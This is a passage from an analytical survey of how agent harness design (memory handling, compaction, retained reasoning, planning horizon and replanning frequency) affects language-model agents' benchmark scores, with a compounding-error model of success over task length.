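| Notes | Whatever the model chose to write down, perhaps "block on grey square holds door open" | Anything it didn't think worth noting |
| Retained reasoning | Its thinking at step 90, including the ideas it ruled out | Nothing until the context fills up |
| Compaction | A summary of the early steps, and the recent ones in full | Details missing from the summary |
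| Retrieval | Past steps or past games that a search matches to this one | Anything the search misses |

Keeping the raw history in the prompt is the safest option for short games. But at about 4,000 tokens per frame, 200 frames take 800,000 tokens, which is more than many models accept. Models also get worse at finding relevant details as the prompt grows.

A sliding window drops the oldest material. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that do automated research, defines the rule exactly. If the history before step t is a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ and the space available is B, the harness keeps aⱼ, …, aₜ₋₁, where

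j = min{k : |(aₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)| ≤ B}

The rule keeps the longest run of recent items that fits. It drops items by age alone, so it discards an important discovery from step 15 before a pointless move from step 170.

When the context reaches a set size, compaction replaces the older part of the history with a summary written by the model, and the harness continues with that summary and the recent part. The next compaction summarises the summary. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a harness for personal assistants, warns that errors in this process are silent, build on each other and can't be undone once the original history is gone. For example, if a summary recorded Opus 4.7's mistaken teleport theory from ka59 as a fact, the theory could stay in the context after the frames that contradicted it were gone.

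Some harnesses reduce this risk by keeping the original records. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) describes one in which the model decides when to summarise and which steps to cover, and can retrieve the archived steps later. Another approach, called folding, keeps a short digest of every past attempt and lets the model choose which attempts to read in full.

Many models generate private reasoning before they reply, and the harness can either include this reasoning in the history it passes back at the next step or discard it. The harness can combine retained reasoning with a sliding window or compaction, though the extra text fills the context sooner.

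An agent can keep its notes as code instead of prose. The agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) writes rules of the game as short programs and runs them against the log of everything that has happened. A mismatch between a program's prediction and the log shows that the rule is wrong. An earlier version kept prose notes, which it condensed from 2,416 entries to 106 but couldn't test this way. RHAE counts only game actions, so these checks don't count against the score. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do something similar when the model had a sandbox for running code. In tu93, a maze with guards, the model wrote a route finder, extended it to handle combat and then moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

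### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3 and found two problems with memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol still had its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans or insights behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That limit allows roughly 40 frames, which covers 40 actions if each returns one frame, but only about six if each triggers a seven-frame animation.

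OpenAI ran the 25 public games through its own API with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI says the model spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch every turn.

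Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from a different set of games, the semi-private set that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would make the gain look fivefold, when on the same games it was nearly threefold. It's odd that Sol did better on the public games, because ARC Prize describes them in its testing policy as harder and expects lower scores on them. Its policy is to run each test only once, so luck may be part of the reason.

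ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

The experiment also casts doubt on ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5's play in the spring, which concluded that the model had trouble settling on a theory. In ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but kept returning to the idea that the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. A model that loses its reasoning after every action might well behave this way even if it could settle on a theory under normal conditions. We can't determine which explanation is right from the transcripts alone.

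### GPT-6 Astra by reasoning effort

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses, while the Provider Adapter harness retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

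| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

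The headline comparison is between 62.7% at maximum effort in one harness and 99.9% at high effort in the other. When both harnesses use the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort.

Effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 points in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because the model has to do more of its thinking within a single reply in the Standard harness. It has to work out again later anything it didn't write down in that reply. More effort makes it more likely to understand the game within one reply, and probably to write better notes. In the Provider Adapter, the model can continue its earlier reasoning, so a little thinking at each step adds up over a hundred steps.

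Astra's notes were good compared with those of earlier models. In the game s5i5, it developed a shorthand in which "rotate=(49,18)" recorded which button turned a mechanism. But notes like these record conclusions and omit most of the reasoning behind them, which the model might need when a conclusion turns out to be wrong.

The 100% cap on RHAE also hides some of the effect of effort. Costs in the Provider Adapter rise steadily from $17,332 to $23,457 as effort falls. Lower effort should make each reply cheaper, so the model probably took more actions to finish the same games.

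The Provider Adapter, with its better memory, also used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times faster across the 167 pairs of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. In the Standard harness, most lower-effort runs cost far more than the run at maximum effort, presumably because a confused agent keeps playing until it reaches the step budget.

### Which setting made the difference?

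Both comparisons changed retained reasoning and compaction together, so neither shows how much each contributed. OpenAI describes compaction as an improvement on top of retained reasoning, but it published no score for either setting alone. It also switched APIs and measured the context limit in tokens instead of characters, though it says token and character counts are nearly the same for number grids.

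Separating the effects of the two settings would take four runs of the same model: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. The effects might not be additive. With a sliding window, for instance, retained reasoning would eventually drop out along with the old messages, and until then it would take up space that could have held more frames.

In the bottom row of Astra's table, where effort is "none", the model's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" means that the model did no private reasoning, it had no reasoning to retain, so the improvement must come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses, such as how much of the visible conversation they keep. Retained reasoning could still matter a lot at higher effort.

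Strangely, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort in the Standard harness. This may be because a model with no private reasoning writes its reasoning in its visible reply, where the harness can save it. Each score comes from a single run, but 18 points seems like a large gap to arise by chance.

*When the harness decides success* (2026) breaks the gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses into its components for one model. It also cites a study of coding agents by Fan and colleagues, who compared five ways of managing context. The choice of method mattered more with smaller context windows, mainly because good management prevented overflow. Making the dropped material recoverable didn't improve accuracy. If the same is true of games, compaction should help most when observations are long, as with a 4,000-token frame.

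The benefit may also depend on how the model was trained. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so discarding it puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. A model that had learned to rely on written notes might lose much less in the Standard harness, so Sol's 25-point gain is not a reliable estimate of how much these settings would help other models.

### Learning from earlier runs

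The memory in these tests lasts for one game. A harness can also store past runs, so that an agent on its fiftieth household chore can consult the first 49. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such memory modules across 54 combinations of three harnesses, three backbone models and six benchmarks. The modules were adapted to a common interface, so the results may not apply to the original systems.

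The table shows the percentage of 134 ALFWorld chores that agents solved in Lobster, the simplest of the three harnesses. The names in brackets identify the systems Jiang and colleagues adapted.

| What the module adds to the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 14.2 | 64.2 |
| Summaries of the current run (ChatDev) | 32.8 | 11.9 | 64.9 |
| Similar past runs (MetaGPT) | 55.2 | 6.7 | 75.4 |
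| Summaries of similar past runs (Voyager) | 53.0 | 10.4 | 84.3 |
| Rules from successes and failures (OAgent) | 48.5 | 28.4 | 82.8 |
| Linked past runs plus rules (G-Memory) | 59.7 | 31.3 | 79.8 |

Showing the agent similar past runs raised DeepSeek's success rate by 11 points but halved Claude's. Of the nine existing memory modules tested with Claude in this harness, six did worse than no module. But Claude's 14.2% success rate without a module is suspiciously low, since the older Claude 3 Opus solved more than half of its chores with ReAct's prompt. According to the prompt in this study, the household rejects any command outside a fixed list, so Claude may have been failing on format. In that case, the differences between modules might partly reflect how well their text demonstrated valid commands.

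A module's score also depends on the harness. With Claude, the module that extracts rules from successes and failures solved 28.4% of chores in Lobster, 53.0% in LangGraph and 23.9% in Microsoft's Agent Framework. With DeepSeek, the Voyager module ranked first of the nine in Lobster and seventh in LangGraph.

Jiang and colleagues' own system, MemCon, learns when to search the memory, how much to retrieve and when to delete entries. Adding it to G-Memory raised GPT-4.1-mini's ALFWorld score from 59.7% to 67.9% in Lobster, but by less than a percentage point in Agent Framework and not at all in LangGraph. Deleting entries may become more useful as the memory grows. In a series of 400 tasks, MemCon solved 64 of the last 100, while a version that couldn't merge or delete memories solved 56. A difference of that size could be due to chance.

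Some of the study's figures are hard to explain. MemCon scores 68.9% with Claude on 100 planning tasks, but a single pass-or-fail run of 100 tasks can only produce a whole percentage. In a check on three benchmarks, the averages over five runs match the single-run scores to the decimal for all four modules tested. In an appendix, Qwen 3.8 27B solves two or three more ALFWorld chores than DeepSeek in Lobster with every existing module and with none, although the gap would normally vary more across separate runs. The finding that a memory module can help one agent and hurt another is plausible, but the exact numbers need confirmation.

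### Finding the right memory

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested memory retrieval with GPT-5 nano playing tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, where a draw is the best possible result. Before each move, the harness looked up the eight most similar positions from past games. With a direct adaptation of an existing memory system, the agent drew no games, mostly because of invalid moves and unreadable replies. With those problems fixed, it drew 81.8% of its games.

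That version gave every move in a lost game the same bad mark. Rada and Lisý then had the model review each game move by move and periodically condense the reviews into about 20 general rules, which raised the draw rate to 86.8%. The reviews alone gave 82.6%, so the rules seem to account for most of the improvement. A rule such as "block an immediate threat" applies to positions the agent has never seen, whereas a stored position helps only when a similar one comes up.

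Rada and Lisý also tried searching memory by a description of the position instead of the raw board, which lowered the draw rate. They had expected descriptions to help, because two boards that call for the same strategy can look different as text. But the model described the same position differently on different occasions, so the search sometimes missed an exact match already in memory. Searching by the raw board found these matches essentially every time.

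Raw boards work unusually well as search keys in tic-tac-toe because the same few positions keep coming up. In ARC-AGI-3, an exact frame may rarely recur in a useful way, and the program that compared positions in this study reads only the first 256 tokens. If each cell takes one token, that covers the top four rows of a 64-by-64 frame. A larger game would need a different search key, but it would still have to be the same each time the agent sees the same state.

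### When the remembered world has changed

A memory that was correct when stored can later be out of date. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates households over several days, where people and a robot move objects, change device settings and talk about their plans, sometimes out of the robot's sight. The benchmark has 310 questions about these histories and 21 planning tasks. For each question, a memory system selects up to five records for a language model to use in its answer.

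In one example, Bob set his weekend coffee routine to 08:30. Two days later, he set the coffee timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot corrected it to 07:00 the next morning. When an agent using Mem0, a widely used memory system, was asked what time Bob had set by mistake, it answered 08:30. It had retrieved the routine and the correction but not the 04:00 setting.

This kind of error was common. The table shows how often each system found at least one relevant session, what share of the necessary events it found, and the score from 0 to 1 that another model gave its answers.

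| Memory system | Found a relevant session | Necessary events found | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 87.9% | 53.7% | 0.71 |
| A-mem | 83.9% | 35.5% | 0.58 |
| Mem0 | 82.3% | 37.8% | 0.55 |
| GraphMem | 80.6% | 24.3% | 0.46 |
| MemoryOS | 45.2% | 8.5% | 0.31 |

Four of the five systems usually found the right part of the history, but a session can include many changes to the same object. A search for text about the coffee timer returns several records that look equally relevant, and only some answer the question.

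Zhang and colleagues' ObsMem keeps separate records of events, current states, the robot's confidence in each state, and promises or requests. If the robot puts a laptop on the sofa, ObsMem stores the location as observed. If someone tells the robot the laptop is there, it stores the location as reported and treats it as less reliable. When the laptop moves, the new location replaces the old one in the current state, but the old one stays in the history.

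This structure probably helps, but the test favours it because the simulation labels every object and lists who saw each event, whereas a real robot would have to work that out from its cameras. ObsMem also uses an extra model call to choose the final evidence. On a subset of 62 questions, removing that call lowered the answer score from 0.70 to 0.44, while removing access to the record of current states lowered it only to 0.60. Careful selection of evidence may therefore matter more than how ObsMem organises its records.

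The ranking was similar on the planning tasks, where ObsMem scored 0.68 and A-mem came next at 0.54. A typical task needed about eight actions and depended on three remembered facts, such as whether a container was open. There were only 21 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a model that received the entire visible history, so the results don't show whether any of these ways of choosing a few records works better than keeping everything.

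## How many actions the agent plans at a time

A plan, like a memory, can go out of date. If an agent sends ten actions in one reply, the harness can either carry them all out without checking the results or stop and prompt the agent again when something doesn't go as planned.

### The cost of planning ahead

If an agent plans H actions per model call, a task of T actions takes T/H calls. Suppose that after each action, the rest of the plan has a 5% chance of being outdated because something else in the world moved or the model mispredicted the action's result. The nth action is then outdated with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, which is 37% for the tenth.

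| Planning horizon | Model calls for 100 actions | Chance that the plan's last action is outdated | Share of all actions outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20 | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 37% | 20% |
| 20 | 5 | 62% | 36% |

In practice the longer plans would need more calls than this, because the agent has to make up for the outdated actions.

Stopping a plan early avoids most of the problem. If the harness detects immediately that a plan is outdated, a ten-action plan runs for about eight actions on average. A hundred actions then take 12 or 13 calls instead of ten, and none of the actions comes from an outdated plan. This only works if the harness can detect that something went wrong. A refused action is easy to detect, but an object that moved out of sight may produce no signal.

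*LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a test of planning in grid worlds, includes an example of blind execution. The first twelve actions of a plan worked as intended, but the environment rejected the thirteenth. From then on, the agent's position no longer matched the plan. A harness that stopped at the first rejected action would have limited the damage to that action.

### Longer plans in three maze games

In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues tested planning horizons of 1, 5 and 10 actions. They built three navigation games in GVGAI, a framework for simple arcade-style games. In the first, the agent walks through a maze to a door. In the second, it needs a key to open the door. The third adds red and blue keys with matching doors. Each game has five levels, on grids from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10.

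Four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model played every level, with thinking (reasoning before the reply) on or off. The prompt either included or omitted a causal description, a structured account of what each action and collision does. Two trials per combination would make 1,440 runs. The harness carried out each plan in full before prompting the model for another. The table shows averages over all models.

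| Setting | Win rate | Completion rate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal description off | 24.6% | 79.1% | 46.1 |
| Causal description on | 25.0% | 80.9% | 36.5 |
| Thinking off | 7.8% | 98.6% | 0.5 |
| Thinking on | 43.3% | 59.7% | 85.8 |
| Horizon 1 | 17.8% | 76.6% | 53.1 |
| Horizon 5 | 26.2% | 80.7% | 40.3 |
| Horizon 10 | 31.0% | 82.9% | 29.9 |

Thinking had by far the largest effect on wins. The causal description made almost no difference overall, raising the 8B model's win rate by 2 points and lowering the 4B model's by 5. Longer horizons improved all three measures, but not for every model. The next table shows win rates by model, with seconds per step in brackets.

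| Model | Horizon 1 | Horizon 5 | Horizon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% (62) | 39.2% (31) | 54.2% (21) |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% (69) | 37.5% (30) | 38.3% (38) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.6% (24) | 27.5% (21) | 27.0% (6) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.8% (56) | 0.0% (78) | 0.9% (50) |

### Better planning, or just more time?

An agent that takes less time per step can take more steps before a time limit. The games' rules end a run after 6,000 steps, which would take about six days at 86 seconds per step, so a much shorter limit must have ended many of the runs with thinking on. If that limit was on clock time, the 8B model could have taken three times as many actions at horizon 10 as at horizon 1.

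The completion rates don't show how much this mattered. For the 8B and 4B models together, wins rose from 62 to 111 out of 240 between horizons 1 and 10, while completed runs rose from 187 to 210. So at most 23 of the 49 extra wins can come from the rise in completed runs. But Jiwatode and colleagues also count a timeout as a completed run. Nothing in these games can kill the player, so every completed run that wasn't a win must have reached some limit. Some of those runs could also have been wins with more time.

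The times per step suggest that speed was only part of the explanation. The 4B model's win rate doubled when its time per step halved, and then both levelled off. The 1.7B model got more than three times faster between horizons 5 and 10 without winning more. The 8B model's win rate rose most between horizons 5 and 10, although its time per step fell more between 1 and 5. A cleaner test would give every agent the same number of actions and no time limit.

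Some runs also seem to be missing from the averages. The published percentages are consistent with 478 runs at horizon 1, 466 at horizon 5 and 439 at horizon 10, but the design calls for 480 at each. If the missing runs were all failures, the overall gain from horizon 1 to 10 would shrink from 13 points to about 11, and the 1.7B model's gain would nearly disappear. The 8B and 4B models have no missing runs, so their gains are unaffected.

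A longer plan may also have served as memory, because the prompt contained the rules, the available actions and the current grid, but no history. At horizon 1, the agent had to find its route again at every step and could switch routes halfway, whereas at horizon 10 it followed one route for ten moves. The longer horizon might help less in a harness that retains the model's reasoning, because the agent could then follow a planned route while still sending one action at a time.

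These games suit long plans unusually well because only the player moves. The models are also small. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly every maze they were given, so the size of the gain here is weak evidence about current frontier models.

### How often to replan

An agent can also plan less often while still choosing each action separately. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) called the model for every action but asked for a new written plan only every k steps. Between plans, the model could see its current plan and the latest observation. Changing k changes how long a plan lasts, but the planning horizon stays at one action.

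In their framework, a new plan is worth making when

E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

V is the expected future reward from following a plan. The three costs are the text the model has to write, the time it takes to write it, and the instability from changing plans too often. The time cost was zero in the experiments because the games paused while the model wrote.

Llama 3.3 70B did best when it planned at intermediate frequencies, both in Crafter and in a game of finding a route through a partly hidden graph, with 100 random starts in each. In the graph game, the agent that planned at every step returned most often to the node it had just left. The agent that never planned also backtracked a lot. This fits the idea that a plan helps an agent stay on course as long as the agent doesn't keep replacing it.

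The best planning frequency depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse at Crafter as it planned more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph game with no plan or with one made at the start. It also did badly at Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it sometimes confused the tag for plans with the tags it had learned to use for thinking. Models told to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues then trained the 8B model to decide when to plan. It slightly outscored the untrained 70B model on Crafter while generating 85% less text.

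*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite pattern on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks. Its agent succeeded most often when it updated its plan at every step. Updating every five steps lowered the success rate by about 15% and lengthened the average run to 24.5 steps, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two. But the agent had trained only with a new plan at every step, so this comparison doesn't show how often an agent without that training should replan.

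*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested a controller that pushes a block around a surface without using a language model. It solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, about 17 when it replanned every four steps, and 12.9 when it replanned every six. Frequent replanning probably helps here because each new plan corrects small errors in the predicted motion while keeping the same goal, but a language model may choose a different goal when it replans.

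An agent can also replan only when something unexpected happens. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. A language model chooses skills that take many steps, such as fetching an ingredient, while a small statistical program estimates which skill the partner is using. If that estimate is stable and confident but the partner does something unlikely under it, the harness interrupts the agent's current skill and prompts the model for a new one.

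The table shows results for one kitchen and one group of partners, using GPT-4o.

| When the agent interrupts its skill | Average reward | Replans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1190 | none |
| Every ten steps | 1490 | 43 |
| When the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1510 | 169 |
| When another language model advises it | 1480 | 119 |
| When the partner contradicts expectations | 1533 | 2 |

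The four interrupting agents effectively tied on reward, since rewards varied by about 400 between episodes and each average covers only 20 episodes. The main difference between them is how many times they replanned. With another group of partners in the same kitchen, this method earned 337, less than the 515 earned by interrupting every ten steps.

A comparison with ProAgent, an earlier agent that doesn't revise its beliefs about its partner during play, suggests why interruption helps. In this kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's skill about equally well, at 79% and 78%. But even when ProAgent identified it correctly, it chose or continued an unsuitable skill 41% of the time, compared with 20% for Goel and colleagues' agent.

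### Whole tasks and subtasks in robotics

Robots often plan at two levels. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from AutoLab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a VLA controller that predicts 50 small movements at a time. It carries out at most 32 of them, which takes about a second, then takes a new observation and replaces the rest. A higher-level vision-language model can select the subtask.

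AutoLab compared two controllers on 12 simulated household chores, with ten attempts per chore for each controller. The first received only the whole task, such as bringing water, and finished 55 of 120 attempts (45.8%). The second also received the current subtask and finished 37 (30.8%). The biggest difference was on bringing water, where the first controller succeeded eight times and the second three times.

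This evidence against subtasks is weaker than it looks, because AutoLab trained the two controllers separately and compared them using only the first of the first controller's three runs. Over all three runs, that controller averaged 39.7%, which narrows the gap from 15 points to 9 and makes chance a plausible explanation.

A second experiment used one controller, trained with subtasks, for every condition. It finished 36 of 120 attempts (30.0%) when given only the whole task and 37 (30.8%) when the vision-language model also chose subtasks, so naming the subtask during the run made almost no difference. Two other schedulers used information from the simulator to decide when to move to the next subtask. The controller did slightly worse with these, finishing 25.0% of attempts when the subtasks had a fixed order and 27.5% when the order was flexible.

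Finishing one subtask doesn't guarantee that the robot is ready for the next. It may have picked up a bottle but be holding it in a way that makes pouring impossible. The right order can also vary. In 200 human demonstrations of packing a toolbox, people opened the lid before collecting any tools in 161 and picked up and put back a tool first in 39.

A planner can allow for failures by revising its list of subtasks as it goes. In the system from *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model looks at the scene every 100 controller steps. It rewrites the lists of finished and remaining subtasks and draws a path for the robot's hand on the camera image. If a grasp fails, the subtask stays on the remaining list. In one example, the robot picked up sushi instead of corn, and the planner added the subtask "Drop the sushi".

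On VLABench, a test of robot manipulation that requires some reasoning, this system averaged 0.39, compared with 0.24 for the controller alone. The largest gain was on tasks with indirect instructions, from 0.17 to 0.42. However, Liu and colleagues also trained the controller to follow the drawn paths. To measure the benefit of replanning alone, they would need to compare this system with one that draws paths but makes its list only once.

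### When the game doesn't wait

All else being equal, turn-based games favour short planning horizons, because the game state doesn't change while the model reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous, in contrast to real-time environments, which keep changing.

In a real-time game, the model's response time sets the minimum number of actions the agent must plan at a time. Suppose a game advances ten ticks a second and the model takes half a second to reply. The agent needs at least five actions per reply to have one ready for every tick. The first action runs five ticks after the observation it is based on, and the last runs nine ticks after. If there is a 5% chance per tick that something makes the plan outdated, the last action is outdated 37% of the time. A model that takes two seconds to reply needs 20 actions per reply, and the last is outdated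 86% of the time.

If the agent has no action queued, the game may continue the previous one. In an example from *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which uses the game Snake, the snake kept moving down until the model's command to turn left arrived. It then turned too late and hit a fatal decoy. The same command might have been safe in a version that paused while waiting for the model.

The best amount of thinking can change within a single game. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) gives the example of Tetris, where a model can compare many placements while a piece is high above the stack but has to decide quickly as the piece gets close. An agent can also run quick and slow reasoning together. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) found that an agent combining the two consistently beat agents with only one as games got harder and time pressure rose.

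Response time also depends on factors unrelated to the model's skill, such as the hardware and how busy the provider's servers are. In a real-time test, or a turn-based one with a clock limit, a faster graphics card could raise the same model's score. To measure decision quality, testers should pause the game while the model responds and limit the number of actions instead of the time. If they want to measure real-time performance, they need to include the delay and report the hardware.

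### Fixing the horizon in a benchmark

The horizon a benchmark uses can change how far apart two models appear. In the maze games, the 8B model led the 4B model by 15 points at horizon 1, by 2 at horizon 5 and by 16 at horizon 10. The 4B and 1.7B models tied at horizon 1, but the 4B model led by 10 points at horizon 5. Each score comes from only about 120 runs, so some of this variation is probably noise.

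Planning one action at a time favours agents that stay consistent from call to call and makes slow models expensive to run. A long fixed horizon favours models that accurately predict the results of their actions. It penalises agents that rely on checking as they go, even if they would do well with frequent feedback.

Some tests let the agent choose how many actions to plan at a time. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) accepts several actions per reply, and GPT-4o averaged 2.6 calls for 12.9 actions on manipulation tasks. But more than ten invalid actions can end a run early, so one long, mistaken plan can use up most of that allowance before the model is called again. In ARC Prize's competition for open-source ARC-AGI-3 agents, the second-placed entry queued one to four actions per call, according to *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). The RHAE score doesn't count model calls, so queuing saves computation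 without directly improving the score.

A limit on model calls puts agents that plan only a few actions at a time at a disadvantage, even when the rules allow plans of any length. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes two GPT-6 Astra agents trying to open a door with a robot arm. One moved the handle a few centimetres per call and was still pulling when it reached its limit of 40 calls. The other opened the door with a single long plan, a program that worked out the hinge's position and pulled the handle along the whole arc, with checks to stop it if a movement fell short or the grip slipped.

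A fairer default would let each agent choose how many actions to plan at a time, up to a stated maximum, and interrupt a plan when the environment rejects an action. The tester can then limit the total number of actions, a count that doesn't depend on how the agent groups them, and report model calls and response time separately.

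## How success falls as tasks get longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, regardless of how many actions it plans at a time. Long tasks also tend to differ from short ones in other ways, such as having harder steps or leaving fewer spare steps before the step limit. A simple model that ignores those differences shows how much of the drop in success could come from length alone.

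### The compounding-error model

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the run. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

The approximation works when p is close to 1.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 50% length |
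|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, so small gains per step can look like sudden jumps on long tasks. If three successive models get 95%, 99% and 99.9% of single steps right, progress seems to be leveling off on a single-step test, but the same models would score 0.6%, 37% and 90% on a 100-step task.

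*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short tests understate progress. Each time a model halves its single-step error rate, its 50% length doubles, but its single-step score rises by less than it did with the previous halving.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether p stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge beyond the prompt, and every step was about equally hard.

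Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. For a model with a constant 99% success rate per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. Formatting errors, which affected around 10% of samples, may explain some of the shortfall.

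Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set mix of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so a long history alone didn't lower their accuracy much. They made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning", and suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of errors.

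Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the harness had removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Showing only the most recent turns also helped a model without reasoning, but that works here only because the running total summarizes all the earlier turns.

It's less clear how much self-conditioning affects agents in games. Sinha and colleagues read annotations of failed runs from ALFWorld and estimated that 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that repeats a bad command after the game replies "Nothing happens" may just lack useful feedback.

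Another test measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the compounding model, GPT-5's result implies 99.99% success per step and Gemini's implies 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would therefore account for an 18-fold difference in task length. These models are more than a year old, so the ratio is more informative than the step counts.

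### Recovery and the step budget

In most games, some errors only waste time. If a failed step costs one turn and changes nothing else, the agent succeeds as long as at least n of its B turns work:

P(success) = Σ C(B, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴮ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n to B

The table applies this to an agent that gets 80% of its steps right.

| Steps needed | Any error ends the run | Errors waste a turn, budget of 30 | Errors waste a turn, budget of twice the steps needed |
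|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15 | 4% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 1% | 97% | over 99% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 43% | over 99% |

With a fixed budget of 30 turns, success falls sharply as tasks lengthen from 20 to 25 steps, even though the agent is just as reliable on the longer tasks. A tester could mistake this for a limit on the agent's ability to plan. A budget that grows with the task, like ARC-AGI-3's limit of five times the human baseline, mostly avoids the problem.

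Even when an agent can recover from most errors, the risk of an irreversible one compounds with each step. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and one error in ten is fatal, 0.1% of steps end the run. With a step budget generous enough to recover from the other errors, the agent would succeed half the time on tasks of 693 steps, compared with 69 steps if every error were fatal. We should therefore expect success to fall faster with length in Sokoban, where a bad push can be permanent, than in ALFWorld.

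### When longer tasks have harder steps

If steps differ in difficulty, the hardest ones can matter more than the number of steps. An agent with a 99.9% chance of success at each of 99 steps and a 50% chance at one other step completes the task 45% of the time. Doubling the number of easy steps lowers that only to 41%.

*LLM-BabyBench* is a good test of the constant-p model because its rules, commands and goals stay the same while the required plan gets longer. The language model sees the whole grid as text and has to write a complete plan in one reply. The table shows the success rate by the length of a reference solution. The figures in brackets are the per-action success rates that would produce those results under the constant-p model. They use the benchmark's typical lengths of 7 actions for the shortest group and 37 for the longest.

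| Model | Up to 10 actions | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–30 | 31 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.2% (98.2%) | 88.1% (99.0%) | 72.1% (98.2%) | 59.6% (98.0%) | 36.4% (97.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% (99.96%) | 92.9% (99.4%) | 76.9% (98.6%) | 48.1% (97.2%) | 22.2% (96.0%) |
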